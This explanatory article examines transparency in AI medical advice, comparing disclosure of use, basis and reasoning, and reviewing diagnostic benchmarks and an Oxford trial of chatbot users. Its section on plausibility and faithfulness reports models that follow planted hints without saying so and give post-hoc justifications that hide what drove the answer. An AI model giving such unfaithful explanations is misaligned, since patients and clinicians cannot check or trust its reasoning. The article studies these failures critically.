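# Transparency about AI-assisted medical advice: disclosed reasoning and unverified diagnostic suggestions from language models

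## What it means to disclose the reasoning behind AI medical advice

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Many people now type their symptoms into these chatbots, which reply with possible diagnoses, usually advice on what to do next, and an explanation that reads like a doctor's reasoning. Some physicians use similar models for clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. At its simplest, transparency about such advice means that the person who receives it learns something about where it came from. What they learn varies a great deal, and so does its value to a patient deciding whether to call an ambulance.

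### Who uses these tools

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week brought health-related questions to ChatGPT in July. The January figure was 230 million, according to *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, from the trade outlet Fierce Healthcare. The count is OpenAI's own and includes people who want help with a lab result or an exercise routine as well as those who want a diagnosis.

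KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March. In the past year, 27% had used AI to look up symptoms or health conditions, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek care. Of those who had used it for physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. In KFF's June poll (2026), 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, though a poll cannot show whether they are right.

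The American Medical Association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the widely cited figure that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. The survey itself, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), shows that this figure combines the 72% who use at least one application with another 9% who are unsure which ones their practice offers. Most of that use has little to do with diagnosis. The most common use is summarizing medical research, at 39%, while 17% of physicians use AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

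### An invented case

In an invented case, a woman of 56 opens a chatbot at nine in the evening and types: "Tight feeling in my chest since this afternoon, on and off. I get heartburn, so it's probably that. I take tablets for blood pressure. Should I worry?" She doesn't know it matters that the tightness began while she was carrying shopping upstairs, eased when she sat down, and has since come back while she was resting, and she leaves this out.

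The model uses her message to produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain her symptoms. It lists acid reflux first, a strained chest muscle second, and angina (too little blood reaching the heart muscle) third. It then gives a disposition, the recommended next step, which is to take an antacid and see a doctor this week if the feeling persists. The explanation underneath reads, "Your history of heartburn, and the fact that the tightness did not start with exertion, make reflux the most likely cause." She finds this sensible, takes the antacid and goes to bed.

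The advice was wrong. Someone of her age with high blood pressure needs an ambulance if she has chest tightness that starts with effort and then returns at rest. Recommending less urgent care than a condition needs is called under-triage.

Researchers often study such failures with vignettes, which are short written patient cases given to models or people. They score the list of diagnoses by top-1 accuracy (how often the correct one comes first) or top-k accuracy (how often it appears among the first k). If the woman has angina, this list fails on top-1 and passes on top-3, but the disposition is still wrong for her because it fits only the first two diagnoses.

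What the patient reports is the first step in the reasoning, and it can determine the rest. Andrew Bean, who studies AI systems at Oxford, described a real example in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. Two people gave a chatbot the same scenario, a life-threatening condition, in slightly different words. The one who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" was told to go to the emergency room immediately. The other was told to take aspirin and stay home for the night.

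### Disclosure of use, of basis and of reasoning

"Disclosing AI" can mean three things, and a rule or a product that provides one of them need not provide the others.

Disclosing AI use means stating that AI was involved. The woman in the example doesn't need to be told, since she opened the chatbot herself. Disclosure matters more when the advice reaches a patient through somebody else. In the American Medical Association's survey, for example, 19% of physicians reported using AI to draft replies to patients' portal messages. A patient who learns this can ask whether a doctor read the reply before it was sent, but she cannot tell from the disclosure whether the reply is correct. Physicians do not seem to expect much from this kind of disclosure. When the association asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting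 it, further requirements to disclose AI use to patients came last. Patients often do not disclose their own AI use either. About 30% of physicians think most of their patients are probably using AI, but only 8% say most of their patients acknowledge it.

Disclosure of basis means stating the data, sources and known accuracy behind the advice. For the chest-pain answer, it might state that the model had one typed message and no medical record, that it drew on a named guideline, and that it underestimated the urgency of a given percentage of cases in tests on chest-pain vignettes. A reader could then open the guideline, notice what information was missing, and decide how much to trust the answer. General warnings are much less useful. OpenAI's announcement states that ChatGPT can make mistakes and encourages people to verify important information, but this applies to every answer, so it doesn't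 help readers tell good answers from bad ones. Lists of sources also need checking, because in a *BMJ Open* study of five chatbots, reported in The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*, no chatbot produced a complete and accurate reference list for any prompt, though the answers often sounded confident.

Disclosing the reasoning shows the steps that led to the conclusion. In the invented case, only this kind of disclosure could have let the woman catch the error on the spot, because the explanation contains a claim about exertion that she knows is false. She would still have to notice the claim and see why it mattered.

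A reader can treat the reasoning steps a model displays as an argument, checking whether the facts are right and the conclusion follows. How the text was produced doesn't matter for this purpose. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's ability to verify a claim for themselves predicted their reliance on AI better than the presence of an explanation did. A reader can also treat the steps as a record of how the model arrived at its answer, but this works only if the record is true.

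### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to its reader, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's answer. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose that someone deletes "so it's probably that" from the woman's message, leaves in her history of heartburn, and runs it again. The model now lists angina first and recommends an ambulance. Her own guess had therefore changed the original answer. The original explanation was plausible, because a history of heartburn is a good medical reason to think of reflux, but it was not faithful, because it did not mention her guess.

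The explanation "Reflux ranks first because your message proposed it" would be faithful, though no doctor would accept it as grounds for a diagnosis. The user would still have been better off with it, because she would have known that the model was repeating her own guess.

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) give a hypothetical example in which a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but the prediction is actually based on the number of days since the last visit or the weekday of the appointment. A physician reassured by the stated reasons may accept the prediction without further scrutiny. They argue that medicine needs faithful explanations even when these are not plausible, but that a student who wants to learn how to calculate a factorial is better served by a clear textbook method than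 by an account of what the model did.

Disclosure matters to a patient because she can check only what the explanation contains. One could object that the origin of the advice hardly matters to her if the stated argument is sound and the disposition is right. But the explanation left out the influence of her guess, so she could not have discovered it by reading carefully. An unfaithful explanation also does not help a clinician predict when the same model will fail with the next patient.

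Neither property is the same as accuracy, which is only whether the answer is correct. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for medical questions. Three commercial models in their study scored between 86% and 92% but also followed planted hints, often without mentioning them. Faithfulness is much harder to score than accuracy because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies instead, and their conclusions can vary by task and model (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

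"Faithfulness" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work on AI errors often uses the word for agreement between the output and what the user supplied. The chest-pain explanation is unfaithful in that sense too, since the woman never wrote that the tightness was unrelated to exertion. Here, "faithfulness" always refers to the reasoning.

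### Which text the reader sees

Displayed reasoning is any explanation shown to the reader. It can be the model's chain of thought, which is step-by-step text written before or with the answer, but many products show a summary instead. For the chest-pain message, the raw chain of thought might run to a page and include a line such as "user suspects heartburn, agree and mention the heart as less likely". The summary might read "considered digestive, muscular and cardiac causes", leaving out the one line that would have made the reader cautious.

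She might also ask afterwards why the model chose reflux, and it would then write a new justification for an answer it had already given. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a similar case, in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce text about a model's decision. They conclude that plausibility is the main property of such text and that its faithfulness is not guaranteed. The same caution seems right for a justification on request, because the new text need not match the process that led to the original answer.

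A raw chain of thought is more plausible as a record of the model's reasoning than an explanation written after the answer, because text that comes before the answer can at least influence it. It can still be misleading, however. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the answer may in effect be fixed before the model writes out the steps, which then rationalise it. A study that reports on "the model's reasoning" therefore needs to specify which of these texts its participants read.

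### Reliance, and why an average cannot measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The woman who reads a sensible paragraph and goes to bed shows this bias if she could have spotted the mistake but did not look. The opposite failure is dismissing advice that was right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

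Several common measures of reliance on AI don't show whether that reliance is appropriate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that measure how often people switch to the AI's answer, or how far they move towards it. These figures show the AI's influence, which can be good or bad depending on the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) criticizes the use of agreement with the AI as a measure for the same reason.

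A better method records what people thought before they saw the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes on that plan, which look like this for a patient who needs an ambulance:

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | Stay at home | Calls an ambulance | Correct self-reliance |
| Call an ambulance | Stay at home | Stays at home | Over-reliance |
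| Stay at home | Call an ambulance | Calls an ambulance | Correct AI reliance |
| Stay at home | Call an ambulance | Stays at home | Incorrect self-reliance |

The table does not cover the woman in the invented case, who wrongly suspected heartburn and had the model agree with her. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses a wider definition that includes her, because it counts any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. Two studies using different definitions can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

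Many studies report only how accurate people are with and without the AI. These figures combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong. If a model is right 95 times in 100, a person who accepts all its advice without checking still scores 95%.

Average performance can also improve while people catch fewer errors. In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 240 participants judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time, and some of them were shown more of the basis for it. The fuller display made people more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 pieces of advice, 75 right and 25 wrong, such a display leads people to follow 8 more of the right ones and override 2 fewer of the wrong ones. They would respond correctly 6 more times overall, despite missing 2 more errors.

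That trade may be fair for used cars, but in medicine the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. An unnecessary trip to the emergency room wastes an evening, while an untreated heart attack can kill. Researchers running a trial of medical advice therefore have to report separately what people did when the model was right and when it was wrong.

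## How well language models get from symptoms to a diagnosis

Given enough information about a patient, the best current models usually name the right disease. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 333 clinical tasks from September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 90.7% of the diagnoses right. Other published figures for what seems to be the same ability range from below 20% to almost 98%. Some of this spread comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers pose the questions and grade the answers.

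### Setting the question and marking the answer

Many of the best-known tests use multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, which are easy to find and mark. The options help the model, because it only has to recognise the disease in a list, whereas a patient typing symptoms into a chatbot supplies no list. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study built on a prenatal diagnosis exam, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly on matching questions. But on questions that described a patient, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points less accurate than a chief physician. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites work by Alaa and colleagues in which correct exam answers only weakly predicted correct answers on real cases, and the ranking of models could even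 reverse between the two.

Free-text answers avoid the problem of ready-made options, but then somebody has to decide how close is close enough. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians marked the model's differentials, and the same set of lists yields three very different success rates:

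| What counts as success | o1-preview |
|---|---|
| The correct diagnosis comes first (top-1) | 52% |
| The correct diagnosis appears anywhere in the list | 78.3% |
| The list has the correct diagnosis, or a very close or potentially helpful one | 97.9% |

The 52% figure is the relevant one for a patient who acts on the first suggestion. A doctor who works through the whole list can expect something closer to 78%. The 97.9% figure matters mainly to someone trained to work out the right disease from a related one.

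When a question has several right answers, the marker can give partial credit or accept only a perfect response. Partial credit can hide serious omissions if every item counts the same. Jiang and colleagues describe a test by Ismail and colleagues with five deliberately difficult scenarios, in which clinicians weighted each item. Models satisfied 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes items, but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the items that the clinicians considered essential to safety.

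Most benchmarks also give the model the complete case, after a clinician has already asked the useful questions and ordered the useful tests. In *MeDxAgent*, Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) assembled 4,421 cases across 20 specialties to test models that have to question the patient first. Their best design improved accuracy by 10.3% over a baseline system and closed 52.3% of the gap to a system that had the full information. If the 10.3% is in percentage points, the baseline scored about 20 points below the full-information system, and the best design scored about 9 points below it.

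### What the Rao study counted as failure

Rao, Esmail and colleagues published the most widely reported result of 2026 in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026). They tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. The oldest included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newest included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

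The 29 cases came from the teaching section of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case starts with the patient's history and symptoms, then gives the physical examination and laboratory results. Along the way, the model has to provide a differential, the right tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment plan. A model that did badly on the differential still received the next information, so an early mistake did not prevent a correct final diagnosis. The researchers ran every case three times on each model and collected 16,254 responses, from which the number of questions works out at 258.

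For each question, the model had to select all the options that applied. A medical student compared each response with the manual's answer key and gave full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Rao and colleagues defined the failure rate as the share of questions a model did not answer fully correctly. On the differential questions, this rate often exceeded 80%.

The chest-pain case shows how such a figure can arise. Suppose a question lists ten conditions and asks which belong on the woman's differential. Six are correct: angina, acid reflux, muscle strain, a blood clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta, and inflammation around the heart. The other four are appendicitis, gout, a kidney stone and sinusitis. A model selects every correct condition except inflammation around the heart, and none of the wrong ones. It has judged nine of the ten options correctly,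 and its list includes the disease she has, but the response counts as a failure. A model that selected all six correct conditions and added gout would also fail.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right about any single option 85% of the time and that its mistakes are independent. On a question with ten options, it gets all of them right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it fails about 80% of such questions. On a question with three options, it gets all of them right about 61% of the time (0.85³) and fails about 39%. The failure rate roughly halves even though the model's accuracy on each option is the same. How much of the real difference between early and final questions arose this way depends on how many options each question had.

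The study's other results suggest that the models were weaker at the start of a case, but by less than the failure rates imply. Every model's average accuracy across all questions was between 81% and 90%, on a measure that appears to give partial credit. In a statistical model of accuracy on each question, accuracy was 8 points lower for differentials than for questions about tests, and 13 points higher for final diagnoses than for questions about tests. Accuracy was therefore 21 points lower for the early differential than for the final diagnosis.

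The Mass General Brigham press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, states that all the models failed to produce "an appropriate differential diagnosis" more than 80% of the time. Business Standard misreported this, saying that chatbots had "misdiagnosed medical conditions in over 80 per cent of early clinical cases". The differential questions didn't ask for a single diagnosis, and a model could fail one even if its answer included the right disease. The same article faulted the models for ranking the right answer too low, although the marking ignored rank.

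For final diagnoses, Business Standard reports a failure rate of less than 40%, while the hospital's release says every model was correct more than 90% of the time. The paper's main text gives no percentage and says only that models usually answered these questions successfully. The two figures are easiest to reconcile if partially correct answers count as correct in the 90% figure and as failures in the 40% figure, though neither source explains the difference.

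The release also quotes scores from 64% to 78% on a new measure called PrIME-LLM, and these are not accuracy rates either. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five areas (differential, tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions) on a chart with five spokes, then take the area of the resulting shape as a share of the largest possible one. If the accuracies in order around the chart are a₁ to a₅, this comes to

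score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model that is 80% accurate in all five areas therefore scores 0.64, and one that is 88% accurate scores about 0.77. Much of the wider separation between models, which Rao and colleagues present as an advantage over plain accuracy, results from multiplying accuracies together. The models rank in almost the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

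The researchers switched off optional reasoning modes and web search, so their results understate the models' best performance. They did not test physicians on the same questions, and they note that the study was not designed for a comparison with humans. They conclude that models settle on one answer too early, but the failure rate alone can't establish this because lists that are too long and lists that are too short both count as failures.

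### Records from real patients

Teaching cases are tidier than ordinary hospital records. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the records of 300 inpatients at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The models received the patients' notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports. Pairs of specialists reviewed each record and agreed on a reference diagnosis. The researchers then compared the models with the diagnoses the ward doctors had recorded while treating the patients.

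The scores run from 1 to 5 for closeness to the specialists' diagnosis, so they do not translate into a percentage of correct answers. More than half the cases, 161, were ones where the models and the ward disagreed most, which makes the full set unusually hard. The other 139 came from a largely random draw and give a better idea of everyday performance:

| Diagnosis score (1 to 5) | 139 largely random cases | All 300 cases |
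|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (highest) | 3.45 | 3.36 |
| Lowest-scoring model | 3.06 | 2.91 |
| Ward doctors | 2.88 | 2.72 |

All ten models scored higher than the ward doctors, by roughly 0.2 to 0.6 of a point on the random cases. The study's main comparison instead uses a composite score, which is less favorable to the ward doctors because a fifth of it depends on the quality of the differential, and ward notes often contained no structured differential.

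Language models also did most of the marking, because the study needed over 10,000 evaluations, too many for specialists. Bassett and colleagues used a jury of three models, all of which were among the ten being tested, and found no sign that a jury model favoured its own answers. The jury was about one point stricter than the specialists. Its diagnosis scores correlated more closely with the specialists' scores (0.68) than those of a second specialist panel did (0.40), though the second panel marked only 30 cases.

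The reference diagnoses were sometimes questionable too. The most senior specialists re-examined 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the original panel. Against their new diagnoses, GPT-5.1 scored 3.29 on the composite and the original panel 2.57. The test may therefore understate the models' performance on the hardest cases. But 20 cases chosen for disagreement are weak evidence that models outperform specialists, and the senior doctors could see the models' diagnoses when they decided.

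Part of the models' success on these patients came from reading what a radiologist had already concluded. In the first run, the radiology reports were accidentally too blurred to read, although the scans were intact. With legible reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.28, and the average gain across models was about 6%.

### Comparisons with physicians

The strongest evidence from real patients in the models' favour is the emergency-room experiment by Brodeur and colleagues. They took 76 cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and asked OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians for a differential diagnosis at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told whether a physician or o1 had written them, and for most lists they couldn't tell.

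| Exact or very close diagnosis in the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest when the patient arrived, when the record holds the least information. This seems to conflict with the popular reading of the Rao study, that models fail when information is scarce. But the studies had different requirements. In the Boston study, a list of diagnoses passes if it contains the right disease or a very close one, whatever else it includes.

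The sample is small, so the model's lead over the better physician amounts to nine patients at triage and two at admission. The grading was also imprecise, since the two graders gave the same quality score only 54% of the time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called the paper excellent but objected to its press release, which claimed the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The doctors in the experiment wrote second opinions from a text record and made no decisions about patients. Brodeur and colleagues accept that emergency decisions are often about where to send a patient and what immediate treatment to give, rather than the exact diagnosis.

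Working from text put the physicians at a disadvantage, because doctors normally also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. In other experiments in the same paper, the physicians' scores came from earlier research on the same cases. On five cases about treatment decisions, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources and 41% for physicians with GPT-4. On six diagnostic cases, the medians were 97% for the model and 74% for physicians with conventional resources. The 95% confidence interval for the estimated difference on the diagnostic cases runs from −0.4 to 40.9 points, so the result is compatible with no difference. The first version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The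 version in *Science* dropped the word "superhuman" and acknowledges that o1 did not clearly improve on earlier models at listing diagnoses too dangerous to miss.

Physicians worked under much better conditions in OpenAI's HealthBench Professional (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), with unlimited time, web access and tasks matched to their specialty. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, still scored higher. Haste or a lack of reference material is therefore unlikely to explain the physicians' lower score.

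HealthBench results are weaker evidence about diagnosis specifically, because the tests mark a whole reply for qualities such as completeness and communication as well as accuracy. A thorough answer can therefore earn points that a correct but brief one doesn't. OpenAI is also testing its own products on its own benchmark. In the original HealthBench of 2025, GPT-4.1 marked the replies and was also one of the models that outscored the physicians, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's marks agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors agreed with each other.

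### Whether the models had seen the cases before

A model may recognise a published case from its training data and recall the answer. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully rule this out, because the MSD Manual's cases are on the open web. Prior exposure would have raised the scores in their study, so it casts doubt on high scores but can't explain the poor results on differentials.

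Brodeur and colleagues tested for memorization by splitting the journal cases at October 2023, when o1-preview's training data ended. The model's list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the percentages imply that only 34 cases fell after the cutoff, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect of memorization. The six diagnostic cases on which the model scored 97% are better protected against memorization because their owners have never released them publicly. The hospital records from Boston and Johannesburg are also better protected, so memorization is unlikely to explain the models' results there.

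Even if a model has never seen a particular case, it may have learned which answers tend to go with which phrases. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a test of this by Suhana Bedi and colleagues. They took 100 questions from a standard medical exam set and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the only right choice in 68 of them. A model that understands the case should reject every disease listed, while one that relies on familiar pairings may pick the closest. The researchers concluded that the models were not ready for clinical work. However, the altered questions are also harder in themselves, because answering them requires ruling out every alternative instead of recognizing one good answer.

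### Results from mid to late 2026

Some of these findings describe models since replaced by their developers. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and the newest models in the Rao and Johannesburg studies date from late 2025. One result no longer held by April 2025. In HealthBench tests on models from September 2024, doctors could improve a model's answer by editing it, but the later GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians without such editing.

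The gap between free and paid chatbots also appears to have narrowed. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users have had since May, performs about as well as the company's latest frontier models on a combination of health tests. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and its published figures can change. On September 22, it corrected the HealthBench values for GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship.

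Recent models also do well at planning care, although some do better than others. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) scored the choice of tests and first treatment in 150 primary care cases from September on an exploratory scale from 0 to 100. For tests, a Claude Opus model scored 90.3, a Gemini model 72.1 and physicians 66.9. Graders judged the overall plan poor or very poor in 4.7% of cases for Opus, 14.0% for Gemini and 20.7% for physicians.

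*KlinikeBench* gives a less flattering picture of the same generation of models, because it also checks whether a model did the work that should lead to the diagnosis. It records whether the model asked the essential questions and completed the required clinical actions, and a strict pass depends on more than naming the right disease:

| | Correct diagnosis | Essential questions asked | Required actions completed | Strict pass |
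|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 84.4% | 49.8% | 28.8% |

The 31 models in the benchmark diagnosed an average of 73.6% of cases correctly and achieved a strict pass on 13.4%. GPT-5.3-Codex diagnosed 84.4% correctly and achieved a strict pass on 3.6%. Like full credit in the Rao study, a strict pass is hard to earn, and a model can diagnose a case correctly without earning one. The two Claude models asked most of the essential questions, so they fell short mainly on the required actions.

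*KlinikeBench* shows that a correct diagnosis is poor evidence that the model took the steps needed to establish it. The benchmark does not repeat Rao's select-all questions, so it can't settle whether newer models write better early differential diagnoses.

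## What happens when people act on a model's answer without a check

Language models reach high diagnostic scores when they receive a complete written case. A patient at home has to describe her own case and interpret the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps in a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults. The models could usually produce the correct answer, but most participants who used them did not arrive at it.

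### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about fairly common conditions, from a cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). They revised each one until they agreed which of five courses of action was correct: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the diagnoses they would consider, and the researchers combined these lists into an answer key. Every scenario also included details unrelated to the illness, so participants had to work out what to mention.

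The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, which could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a disposition and listed the conditions behind their choice. A list counted as correct if it contained any condition from the key, which was a lenient standard. Each group produced 600 responses.

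| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the correct disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the correct disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

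Given the full scenario on their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but picked the correct disposition (how urgently the patient needed care) in 56.3%.

The paper's abstract describes chatbot users as no better than the control group on either task, but they were worse at identifying conditions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous "red flag" conditions.

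The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Overall, 43% of responses were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. More than half of the chatbot users chose the wrong service, but people who searched the web did so about as often.

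The trial did not record what participants thought before they opened the chat, so its results can't show which of those who ended up wrong had given up a correct judgement because of the model's answers and which had been wrong from the start.

### Where the right answer got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from about 95% when researchers gave them the full scenario. Participants then listed a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one. Some of the drop from 95% to 69% may come from differences in the questions rather than from missing symptoms, because the researchers explicitly asked the models for every relevant condition, while a participant may have asked only what to do.

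To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the participant never added more symptoms. One participant told Command R+ about stomach pain but left out details including where it was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, according to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times article. The scenario described gallstones, which the missing details would have pointed to.

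The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one reply, a model recommended that a participant in the UK call an incomplete US phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line.

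Participants could still overlook a correct suggestion among the others. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, the researchers found that the right diagnosis often came up during a chat but the person was no longer considering it by the end.

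How participants asked and what they trusted also mattered. Several asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's answers could be. Two treated the model like a person when explaining their decisions, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. One seems to have deliberately held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions. Another, with a kidney stone scenario, noticed an error in Llama 3's interpretation of the symptoms and steered the conversation to the right answer. Thirty transcripts are too few to estimate how common any of these behaviors is.

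### Two accounts of one headache

Bean's example of two people who described the same headache and got opposite advice comes from this trial. Both used GPT-4o, and their scenario was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed their messages. The first participant reported "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids and an over-the-counter painkiller. The second wrote, "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told this participant to go to the emergency room.

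Bean told The New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences", but the two messages also differed in substance. Bean and colleagues point out in a note to the transcripts that only the second participant said the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding, so a doctor would find the second message more alarming too.

The advice to the first participant was still dangerous. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, another emergency. A doctor who read that message would have asked how quickly the pain began. GPT-4o's reply contained no question and did not indicate that the speed of onset mattered.

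The wording may not have caused the difference. Each message went to the model only once, and a chatbot can answer the same message differently the next time. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that nobody knows why the advice changed so much.

### Why cheaper tests missed the problem

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on exam questions and simulated conversations. Bean and colleagues checked whether either would have predicted their results.

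The exam questions were 236 items from MedQA, a widely used set drawn from medical licensing exams, and covered the same conditions as the ten scenarios. The study compared the models' exam scores with participants' scores for each model and scenario, once for conditions and once for dispositions. The exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons. In several cases the exam score was above 80% while the participant score was below 20%, and overall the two were largely unrelated. Participants left out information and failed to pick up the right suggestion, and an exam includes neither of those steps.

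The researchers also simulated patients by giving GPT-4o each scenario, telling it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, and having it consult the three models in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the correct disposition 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

Simulated patients' scores also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on disposition, real participants scored only about 2 to 3 points higher, and for conditions the two groups' scores showed no relationship. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the correct disposition either every time or never. Real people differ in what they notice and leave out, while one model playing every patient tends to behave the same way each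 time.

### OpenAI's reply to the trial, and its limits

OpenAI told The New York Times that it had since retired the model in the study and that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions. It cited internal data in which newer models made fewer errors in potentially urgent situations and were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions are relevant here because so many participants in the transcripts left out something important. Bean argues that finding out the missing facts is partly the model's job, as it is a doctor's.

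The reply is partly reasonable, because the trial ran from August to October 2024 and models have improved a great deal since then. But OpenAI's figures measure what the models write, and the larger loss in the trial came after the model had mentioned the right condition. Internal tests can't show whether that loss has shrunk. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages and over time, according to The Express Tribune.

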